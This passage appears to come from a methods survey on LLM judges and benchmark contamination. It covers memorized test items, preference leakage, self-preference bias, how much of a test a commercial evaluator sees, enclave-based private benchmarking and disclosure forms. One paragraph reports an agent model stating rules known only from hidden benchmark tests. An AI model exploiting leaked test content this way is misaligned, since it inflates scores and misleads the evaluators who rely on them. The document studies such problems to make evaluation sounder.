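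*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that RewardBench also favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences, because GPT-4 decided which answers were correct for some of its harder prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) replaced recycled prompts with unseen ones written by people. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on it, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), but the new test is also harder, so the drop does not show how much of the old scores came from memorization.

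*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gave 11 essay-grading judges the first 150 words of essays from two public collections and asked them to continue the text. No judge reproduced significantly more of the real essays than of newly generated ones in either collection. The paper calls such probes "weak detectors" because a judge may have learned an essay's grade without being able to recite the essay.

### Measuring leaks in open-weight models

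*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, from November 2026, used a stricter form of this test. Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. After answering, the model tends to write more questions in the same format, because it only continues text. Testing software normally cuts these off, but here the researchers let the models write until they reached a length limit. They then compared the new questions with the rest of the test set, ignoring any item already in the prompt.

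An item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, all the answer options or accompanying text, and the reference answer. The comparison ignored capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases. For a programming problem, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution; a different working program did not count. After solving one problem from HumanEval, a programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble".

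The table shows the percentage of items that leaked from seven of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1 | 6.7 | 73.8 | 96.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 85.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 80.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.6 |
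| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 12.7 | 12.6 | 13.8 | 14.4 |

The WinoGrande figures are not evidence of a leak, because the items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, and a model that sees one sentence can write the other. A rate of zero does not prove that the training data were clean, because a model may know an item without writing it out. The rule also misses some likely leaks. On HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, ERNIE's rate was only 6.1%, probably because the reference programs are different.

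Marking the leaked items wrong moved ERNIE from first place to last, but lowered MiMo's average score by only 5.0 points, DeepSeek's by 1.5 and Hy3's by 1.3. The adjustment is harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. ERNIE's adjusted HumanEval score of 3.66, down from 100, almost certainly understates its ability to program.

The figures for base models compare four models at a single point in time, so they cannot show whether leakage is accelerating. The evidence of a trend comes from the Kimi models working as agents on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks. According to an automatic judge, on 9 of 63 tasks Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on 1. The increase is worrying, but it involves only one developer and one benchmark.

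These results weaken the case that open-weight evaluators are less contaminated. A team could move its grading to a local model to protect a test from contamination and end up using one of the most contaminated models available. However, researchers could measure the problem only because the developers had released the base models. Customers of a commercial model usually get only the finished chat version, so a commercial model could be just as contaminated and researchers couldn't show it this way.

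Deußer and colleagues found that Jev was unexpectedly good at MMLU's calculation questions, a pattern that two open-weight comparison models did not show. Further probes ruled out shallow memorization, but could not rule out that Jev had memorized whole questions with their answers. Researchers can sometimes get a clearer result with open-weight models. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* estimated contamination ratios of 0.252 for MedGemma-27B and 0.118 for Llama-3.3-70B on public medical questions. Both models were noticeably less accurate on a clean subset.

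The check is even simpler when the training data are open. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists overlaps, such as TruthfulQA questions in the UltraFeedback training set, that researchers found by searching for shared runs of eight words or word pieces. Most developers of open-weight models release the weights without the data, so outsiders have to use indirect tests.

### Preference leakage

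Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when a "student" system learns from answers written by a "teacher" model that is related to the judge. They distinguish three relations between teacher and judge:

- The same model does both jobs.
- One model inherits from the other, because its developer fine-tuned the other model or trained on its outputs.
- The two models belong to the same family, such as different versions of GPT.

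In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues used each set of answers to fine-tune a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the fine-tuned models in pairs on Arena-Hard and on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2.0.

Suppose student A learned from teacher *a*, and student B from teacher *b*. Let W(A, *a*) be the share of comparisons that A wins when *a* is the judge, and W(A, *b*) the share it wins when *b* is the judge. The bias in favor of A is

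bias(A) = [W(A, *a*) − average] / average, where average = [W(A, *a*) + W(A, *b*)] / 2

The bias in favor of B has the same form, and the preference leakage score is

score = [bias(A) + bias(B)] / 2

For example, GPT-4o's student might win 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The average is 50%, so the bias is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. If there are no ties, Gemini's student wins 40% when GPT-4o judges and 60% when Gemini does. Its bias is therefore also 0.20, and the score is 20%. Changing the judge moves each student's win rate by 20 percentage points and changes which student wins.

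The table gives the average scores on the two benchmarks.

| Teachers, also used as judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The scores near zero show that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not favor their own students relative to each other, but not that either judge was fair. If both judges preferred the same style, they could overrate both students compared with human graders and still score zero.

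Li and colleagues then varied the relation between judge and teacher, using Mistral students and judges from the GPT and Gemini families.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

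In the inheritance tests, one Mistral model was trained on the judge's answers, and a second was trained on the first model's answers. The judge favored the second model almost as strongly as one trained directly on its answers, so bias can persist through an earlier round of training that the second model's developer may know nothing about.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Training the student to copy the teacher's full answers gave 23.6%, while training it on the teacher's choices between pairs of answers gave 5.2%. The effect was smallest for mathematics and larger for writing and programming, where several answers may be acceptable. It also grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and no level was clearly safe.

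### Why preference leakage is hard to detect

Developers often don't disclose their training data, so a research team may not know that a system was trained on its judge's output. The judge can't reliably identify these "student" models either. When Li and colleagues asked judges to recognize their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. But a small classifier trained for the task identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students had picked up recognizable traits from the judges.

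Much of the bias seems to come from style and formatting. Rewriting the answers to remove the students' style reduced the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting reduced it to 9.8%. But paraphrasing did not help in a second experiment, which compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels. GPT-4's errors favored related models by 17.8 points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate calibration set was the most effective remedy, reducing the bias to 7.3 points, but it required extra data.

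There is little evidence from real leaderboards. Three Vicuna models, which are related to GPT-4 through their training data, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 was the judge, than on a leaderboard based on human votes. Three models from one developer are too few to show how common the problem is.

### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a judge's bias toward its own text, and it can occur without a student model. In preference leakage, the judge favors another model's text because of how that model was trained. A team can avoid self-preference by never letting a model grade its own answers, but this doesn't prevent preference leakage.

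Self-preference is easy to overestimate. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) notes that a judge may prefer its own answer simply because that answer is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a medical study, avoided this problem by comparing how the judge and a panel of outside judges ranked the same answer. The judges still favored their own answers. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. The bias toward answers from the judge's whole model family was about as large, though that calculation included the judge's own answers.

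In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favor answers from their own model family even when they didn't write them. Judges from four open-weight families compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts. The answers came from models in the same four families, but no judge graded its own text. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and collected 9,312 judgments. The table shows how much support each family's answers received, where 50% means winning half the comparisons.

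| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Each one compares different judges on the same answers, which removes the effect of answer quality. Comparing one judge's judgments of different model families is misleading, because it makes the Qwen judge seem to favor Qwen by 16 points and the Yi judge seem unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

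Adding human verdicts to the analysis did not weaken the effect. Text from a judge's own family was also easier for it to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that predictability causes the preference. Their judges were also unreliable, changing their choice in 55% of pairs when the answers swapped places, and the researchers had to count those pairs as ties.

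These results support the idea that judges favor related models, but they do not show the effect of training on a judge's outputs, because Awuni and colleagues did not train any student models. The preference also does not always appear. In Fiedler's biology comparison, for example, Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3's answers. A shared name is a reason to test for bias, but it does not show the direction of that bias.

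### Unclear family trees

An open-weight judge may still favor a commercial system, because many open-weight models learned partly from the outputs of commercial ones. Alpaca and Vicuna are early examples, and public training sets such as UltraFeedback contain answers from many models. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained versions of Mistral and Qwen because the chat versions might already have learned from other models, but a team evaluating finished products can't do the same.

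The company name is therefore a poor guide to which models' outputs a judge was trained on. A local judge trained on GPT outputs could favor a GPT system, or another open-weight system trained on GPT outputs. Two judges from different companies could share that preference, and their agreement would then look like independent confirmation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that agreement between a judge and the system it evaluates is not automatically independent verification.

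### Checks for recall

The most direct check for recall is to test the evaluator on items written after its release and on older items of similar difficulty. If it does much worse on the new ones, it may have remembered the old ones. New items do not rule out every kind of prior knowledge, because, as Angulo and colleagues point out, a model may have read the documents behind a new question or seen so many questions of the same type that it can answer without the intended reasoning.

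Older texts can also serve as test data if nobody has published their labels. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) tested an annotator on published studies whose human labels for individual texts were not public. A team using such texts also needs to know that nobody has sent the labels to a commercial model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* advises researchers not to share their data and labels until the annotation experiment is finished.

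If new items are too expensive, the team can reword old ones, change names and numbers, or rename categories. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) used rewritten passages to reduce the risk that its judges remembered public relevance ratings, but says that a rigorous contamination audit is still needed. People should check the reworded items, because a rewrite can change the correct answer or make the item harder. For an annotator, the team can also swap two definitions in the codebook, as Mishra and colleagues did, and see whether the labels change to match.

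### Checks for relatedness

Before grading, the team should read the documentation of the judge and of every system, and note which base model each one uses and which models' outputs it was trained on. Often this will be unknown. The team should then regrade a sample with a judge from a model family with no known link to the systems. If the ranking stays the same, a bias specific to the first judge is less likely, though both judges may still have been trained on the same model's outputs.

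The team can learn more from a cross-table. With the ten systems from the earlier example, it could have three judges from different families grade the same answers, and list the judges in rows and the systems in columns. A judge that scores every system five points higher than the other judges do does not change the ranking, so the team should first subtract each judge's average from its scores. It should then read down each column to see whether one judge still scores a system unusually high. If that judge is related to the system, the excess suggests bias.

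When judges rank systems differently, the table can't show which judge is right, so the team needs human grades for those systems, collected as in the earlier check against people. If there isn't time to collect them, the team should publish the ranking from each judge and treat the order of those systems as unsettled.

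## Using a commercial evaluator with limited exposure

A commercial evaluator can be a reasonable choice if no local judge passes these checks or if the test contains nothing secret. The team can still limit how much of the test the provider receives.

Researchers disagree about how cautious to be. Jacovi and colleagues advise withholding test data from any service that doesn't let users exclude it from training, but ordinary paid accounts now allow this. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, propose a stricter rule of thumb that counts a test as leaked once someone shares it online or sends it "over the wire". Most of them work at Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions where entrants exploit any leak they find. The rule makes sense there, but it doesn't account for contracts that ban training.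 For most research teams, exposing a few items under such a contract is a smaller risk than grading the whole test with an inaccurate judge.

### When a commercial evaluator is defensible

A commercial evaluator is easiest to use when the dataset and its labels are already public. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) assessed 56 medical benchmarks on 46 criteria in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. A language model proposed the first scores from published papers and documentation, and three researchers reviewed them. Any provider could have supplied that model without learning anything secret.

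A team can also justify a commercial evaluator if no open-weight model passes validation. In the Luxembourgish labeling study, for example, GPT-5 did well and Gemma 3 27B failed. The team should report which open-weight models it tried and how they failed. The commercial model must pass the same check, and if it also fails, people need to do the grading. The team can first try commercial candidates on public or retired items, so that the models it rejects never receive the current test.

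Finally, the commercial model may be the object of study. Testing whether GPT-5.5 favors its own answers requires using GPT-5.5 as a judge. Such a study rarely needs secret test items, because its findings concern the judge. The team can often use public questions, or new ones it is willing to expose.

### What each protection fails to stop

**Leaving out reference answers** protects the answer key only partly. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the provider might label the questions itself. The provider can also infer answers from its log. If ten systems answer a question and the judge passes three of the replies, the provider has three answers that are probably correct.

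Judges also become less accurate without a reference to check against. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) tested whether three commercial judges could tell if chatbot responses contained invented claims. Without a reference, the judges matched 53.5% to 56.0% of the human labels, compared with about 50% for guessing. They matched 69% to 70% on summaries that came with the source document, though the two sets of texts also differed in other ways.

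For questions with short answers, the team can keep the answer key on its own machine. The commercial model extracts each system's final answer, and a local script compares it with the key. Li, Miao and colleagues tried this on 150 multiple-choice replies. Agreement with the existing labels stayed at 87.3% for GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 91.3% to 86.0% for Jev, though that drop could be due to chance. Extraction is a simple task, so the team should try an open-weight model first.

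**Masking names.** Replacing names helps protect the people in a dataset, but a later model can still learn the rest of the item. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items, which raised its scores to GPT-4's level. Like other alterations, masking can also prevent a provider's filters from recognizing a test.

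**Judging a fixed subset.** A team that sends the evaluator the same 40 of its 500 test items every time never exposes more than 8% of the test. If it drew a new random 40 each month, it would expose about 63% within a year. However, using only 40 items makes the score less precise. For a system that is right 60% of the time, the standard error is 7.7 points with 40 items and 2.2 points with 500. The other 460 items may not be entirely safe, because a model trained on the exposed 40 could learn a pattern that all 500 share.

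**Using items once.** If a team retires an item after one round of judging, a later leak of that item can't inflate the team's future scores. Jacovi and colleagues suggest cheap "single-use" data, such as held-out training examples or synthetic variants of test items, but warn that the estimates are less reliable. Retiring items also prevents the team from testing next year's systems on the same questions.

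**Replacing the whole test regularly.** Sculley and colleagues want a steady supply of new tasks instead of fixed benchmarks, and accept that this makes results harder to reproduce. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, object that constant updates take a lot of work and make it hard to track progress over time. The team can partly solve the tracking problem by running a few older systems on each new test, if those systems are still available.

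The team can attach a marker, which is a random string, to its items. If a later model writes out the string, its developer probably trained it on text that contained the marker. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, uses a 28-character marker. Its software first looks for an exact match, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces, and then for near matches, in case the model has changed or dropped a character.

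*AgentFairBench* puts the same marker in its public repository and on every private item. A match could therefore come from either source, and the repository is hard to rule out because it is public. Using a separate marker for the private items, and a different one for each provider that receives them, would make it easier to tell where a match came from.

Markers do not prevent training, and the absence of a match is weak evidence that no training occurred. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) notes that a developer who can recognize markers can filter them out before training. Discarding the whole request keeps the test item out of the training data, but deleting only the marker leaves the item in and removes the team's means of detecting it. Still, markers take almost no effort to add, and Chen and colleagues found that 49 of the 56 medical benchmarks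 they examined did not address contamination. They named markers and date cutoffs as steps the benchmark developers could have taken.

### Sending only the uncertain judgments

A mixed pipeline uses a local judge for most of the work and a commercial judge for the hard cases. Suppose the team with 10 systems and 500 items sends a commercial judge the 8% of its 5,000 judgments that its local judge is least certain about. This takes 400 calls, but it exposes far more than 8% of the test. Each item has ten judgments, one per system, and sending any of them exposes the item. If the uncertain judgments fall at random, the share of items exposed is

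1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

so the provider receives about 283 of the 500 items. In practice, uncertain judgments probably cluster on hard items, which would reduce the number exposed. But hard items are also the ones on which a later model has most to gain from memorizing the answer.

If the team instead chooses 40 items in advance and sends all ten systems' answers to them, it also makes 400 calls but exposes only 8% of the items. This shows how the local and commercial judges differ on each system, but it doesn't settle the uncertain judgments on the other 460 items. If 8% of those items' 4,600 judgments are uncertain, people could grade the resulting 368 in about 18 hours at three minutes each.

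Real pipelines often escalate much more than 8%. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposed a cascade that starts with a cheap judge and moves to a stronger one only when the cheap judge is unsure. On one set of chatbot answers, the cascade reached a verdict on 79.1% of the comparisons, and models cheaper than GPT-4 made 88.1% of those verdicts. One of these cheaper models was GPT-3.5, which is also commercial, so some of the comparisons they decided were still exposed to a commercial provider.

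Jung and colleagues tested the cascade on pairs of summaries, requiring 90% agreement with people. It reached a verdict on only 55.7% of the pairs. The open-weight Mistral 7B made 28.3% of those verdicts, which covered about 16% of all pairs. The cascade sent the other 84% to at least one OpenAI model.

Li, Miao and colleagues found similar rates with newer models. Their main cascade started with Jev, so every item reached a provider. When they used the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B as the first judge and GPT-6 as the second, their rule for protecting accuracy escalated 45% of RewardBench pairs and 80% of JudgeBench pairs. The table applies the lower rate to the 500-item example.

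| Design | Commercial calls | Items exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial judge for everything | 5,000 | 500 (100%) |
| Local judge first, 45% escalated at random | About 2,260 | About 499 (99.8%) |
| Local judge first, 8% escalated at random | 400 | About 283 (57%) |
| 40 items chosen in advance | 400 | 40 (8%) |
| Local judges only | 0 | 0 |

At realistic rates, a mixed pipeline may save money but protects few items. A better measure of confidence could lower the rate. Jung and colleagues prompted the judge several times, each time with a few examples of one person's preferences, and measured how much the verdicts agreed. This made Mistral 7B's confidence better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, raising its score from 0.457 to 0.632 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method is still far from reliable, but it runs locally, so it doesn't expose any test items.

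Setting the cutoff for escalation can also expose test items, because both judges have to grade the labeled examples used to set it. Li, Miao and colleagues recommend about 100 examples from the same kind of task. Retired items from an earlier version of the test are ideal.

The team can also give the hard cases to a second local judge. *Grading the Unannotated* (2026) describes a competition whose organizers ran Qwen3-Next-80B on a single small machine and used Gemma 4 26B to recheck the two most subjective decisions. Gemma lowered the grade of 6,449 of the 31,557 pairs it reexamined, and the rechecks added about 1% more calls. It could not raise a grade, so this design can correct grades that are too lenient but not ones that are too harsh.

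### Private benchmarking

Private benchmarking runs a model on a test in a protected environment, so the model's owner never sees the test and the test's owner never sees the weights. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea in *TRUCE*, built software for it, and compared three ways to do it when both the test and the weights must stay private.

A trusted third party can receive both the model and the test and run the evaluation. A secure enclave removes much of the need for that trust by using a protected part of a computer, where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The model's owner and the test's owner can also use cryptography, exchanging scrambled messages that let them calculate the result together without revealing their data to each other.

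The table shows Rajore and colleagues' results for Llama 2 7B. They averaged the third-party and enclave times over ten samples, but the data transfer figures are for a full test of 5,153 items.

| Method | Time per item | Total data transferred | What the parties have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third party | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB | The third party's honesty and security |
| Enclave | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB | The chip maker, the cloud company and the software inside |
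| Cryptography | 12.3 seconds | About 199,000 GB | The encryption, and usually that both sides follow the protocol |

The enclave added about 1% to the running time. The cryptographic method would need almost 18 hours for a test that takes under five minutes with a third party. The samples had only 100 tokens each, much shorter than a judging request with an essay and a rubric. The cryptographic method also requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which commercial providers often keep secret.

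Using a third party is technically simple, but the third party can have conflicts of interest. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, warn that a company that runs private tests and also sells services to model developers might favor its clients. They find it easier to trust a neutral public body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has long tested face recognition on secret images. They propose keeping the questions and answers private but publishing what the test measures and the evidence that it does so.

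An auditor can check a private test without seeing all of it. In Rajore and colleagues' method, the auditor inspects 100 randomly chosen items. If fewer than 95% of the items in the test were sound, the chance that all 100 would pass is under 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The owner first gives the auditor a cryptographic commitment to each item, which keeps the item hidden but prevents the owner from swapping in a better one later.

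#### The first trial with a commercial model

Earlier trials of this kind in enclaves were small. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic ran the old public model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial with both a proprietary model and private prompts. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and on a private set from Singapore's AI safety institute. Many of them work at Google or at OpenMined, which makes the software they used.

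The procedure has five steps:

1. One party rents an enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and each party checks that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. Each party uploads its data and code. It may hide trade secrets in the code if a program confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out.
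4. Each party reviews and approves the other's code.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases the results to whomever the parties have chosen.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing the chip maker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review took much more effort. The trial also did not follow the full procedure, because removing all of Google's proprietary code from the model's software would have taken too much engineering. The nonprofit AVERI, the outside evaluator, accepted this even though nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

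Google also owned the cloud service, and its systems signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. The protection against a dishonest cloud company assumes that the company won't collude with the chip maker. When the cloud company also owns the model, the evaluator has to place more trust in the company it wants to keep the prompts from. Renting the enclave from an unrelated cloud company would be a stronger test.

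In this trial, the commercial model was the one being tested, and AVERI's staff graded its AILuminate answers. The same setup could be used for a commercial judge. The provider would load the judge, and the research team would load the answers to be graded, the reference answers and the rubric. But the provider would have to agree, and few research teams have the influence to persuade one. The largest models also need many linked processors, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried the setup on such hardware.

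Al-Lawati and colleagues propose that a test's owner release the intermediate numbers a model calculates while reading a question, instead of the question's text. A model can continue from those numbers to an answer, but standard training needs the words themselves. Other models would need the numbers translated into their own internal format, and providers would have to accept them in place of text. The approach is still at the research stage, and teams can't use it with ordinary commercial APIs.

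### What a paper should report

Readers can judge the risk of a leak only if the team reports in the paper what it sent and under what conditions. The table gives sample entries for a team that used a commercial judge on 40 items of a private law exam.

| Detail | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Access route | Provider's own paid API, with data sharing off and no feedback sent |
| Terms | Commercial terms in force on 2 November 2026, with a saved copy |
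| Retention | Logs kept for up to 30 days, no zero data retention, no batch jobs |
| Items and fields | 40 of 500 items; question, system's answer and rubric, but no reference answer; 400 calls |
| Model | Dated snapshot, temperature 0, called on 3 and 4 November 2026 |
| Validation | Two people graded 200 of the 400 answers; sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.80, with separate figures for each system |

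The team should also publish the IDs of the exposed items, without their text. Later researchers can leave those items out, or check whether new models do unusually well on them. Jacovi and colleagues suggest a shared database of such exposures, which would also help developers keep test items out of training.

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) recommends publishing the exact prompts, the model's settings and, if possible, the evaluation scripts. It also proposes standard labels for access to a test, such as "public", "public without labels" and "private". If a judging run sends a "private" test to three companies, the test's label may need to change.

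### A standard disclosure form

Angulo and colleagues designed a form to accompany each published score. It has four fields:

- **Strata:** the model's scores on named subgroups of the test, such as rare and common diseases
- **Elicitation budget:** the testing software, its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the team combined them
- **Contamination controls:** what the team did about each of five kinds of contamination
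- **Regeneration:** whether the test's owners have published a way to generate new items

The five kinds of contamination differ in what reaches the model. Its training data may contain the test item itself (direct), the source behind the item (derivative), or the outcome the model has to predict (temporal). It may also contain so many similar items that the model can skip the intended reasoning (distributional). The model may also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web (acquired). For each kind, the team writes "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable".

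A leak through a judge would count as direct contamination. Because outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's training data, the accurate entry on the form is often "unknown". Angulo and colleagues ask for a reason with every such entry, so that readers can tell whether nobody could check, the team did not check, or the team knows but can't say. The form has no separate field for the judge's account or retention setting, so those details belong in a note or the methods section.

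Angulo and colleagues examined what researchers already disclose by having two outside coders read 41 documents: 12 reports by developers on their own models, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party evaluations. For one score in each document, the coders recorded whether the document fully reported, partly reported or omitted each of eight pieces of information. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 39% fully reported scores for subgroups, 13% the elicitation budget and 11% the regeneration status. Only 5% fully reported controls against direct contamination, and none covered all five kinds.

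These rates are uncertain because the coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items, with a median of 0.21. When one coder recoded five documents, kappa between the two rounds was 0.84. Some of the low values are misleading because kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the codes are the same. For derivative and distributional contamination, the coders agreed on 79% of documents, and nearly every code was "omitted".

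The disagreement was real for subgroup scores and acquired contamination. Ten of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination were about whether it could apply to the evaluation at all. Angulo and colleagues have since added a rule for deciding this but have not tested it.

The form should be easier to complete than the documents were to code, because a team knows which software it used and what it sent, whereas the coders had to infer what other people had done. The audit did not test this. The form also cannot show that an entry is true. A team that writes "controlled" because its provider promised not to train on the data is relying on that promise, and should say so in the note.
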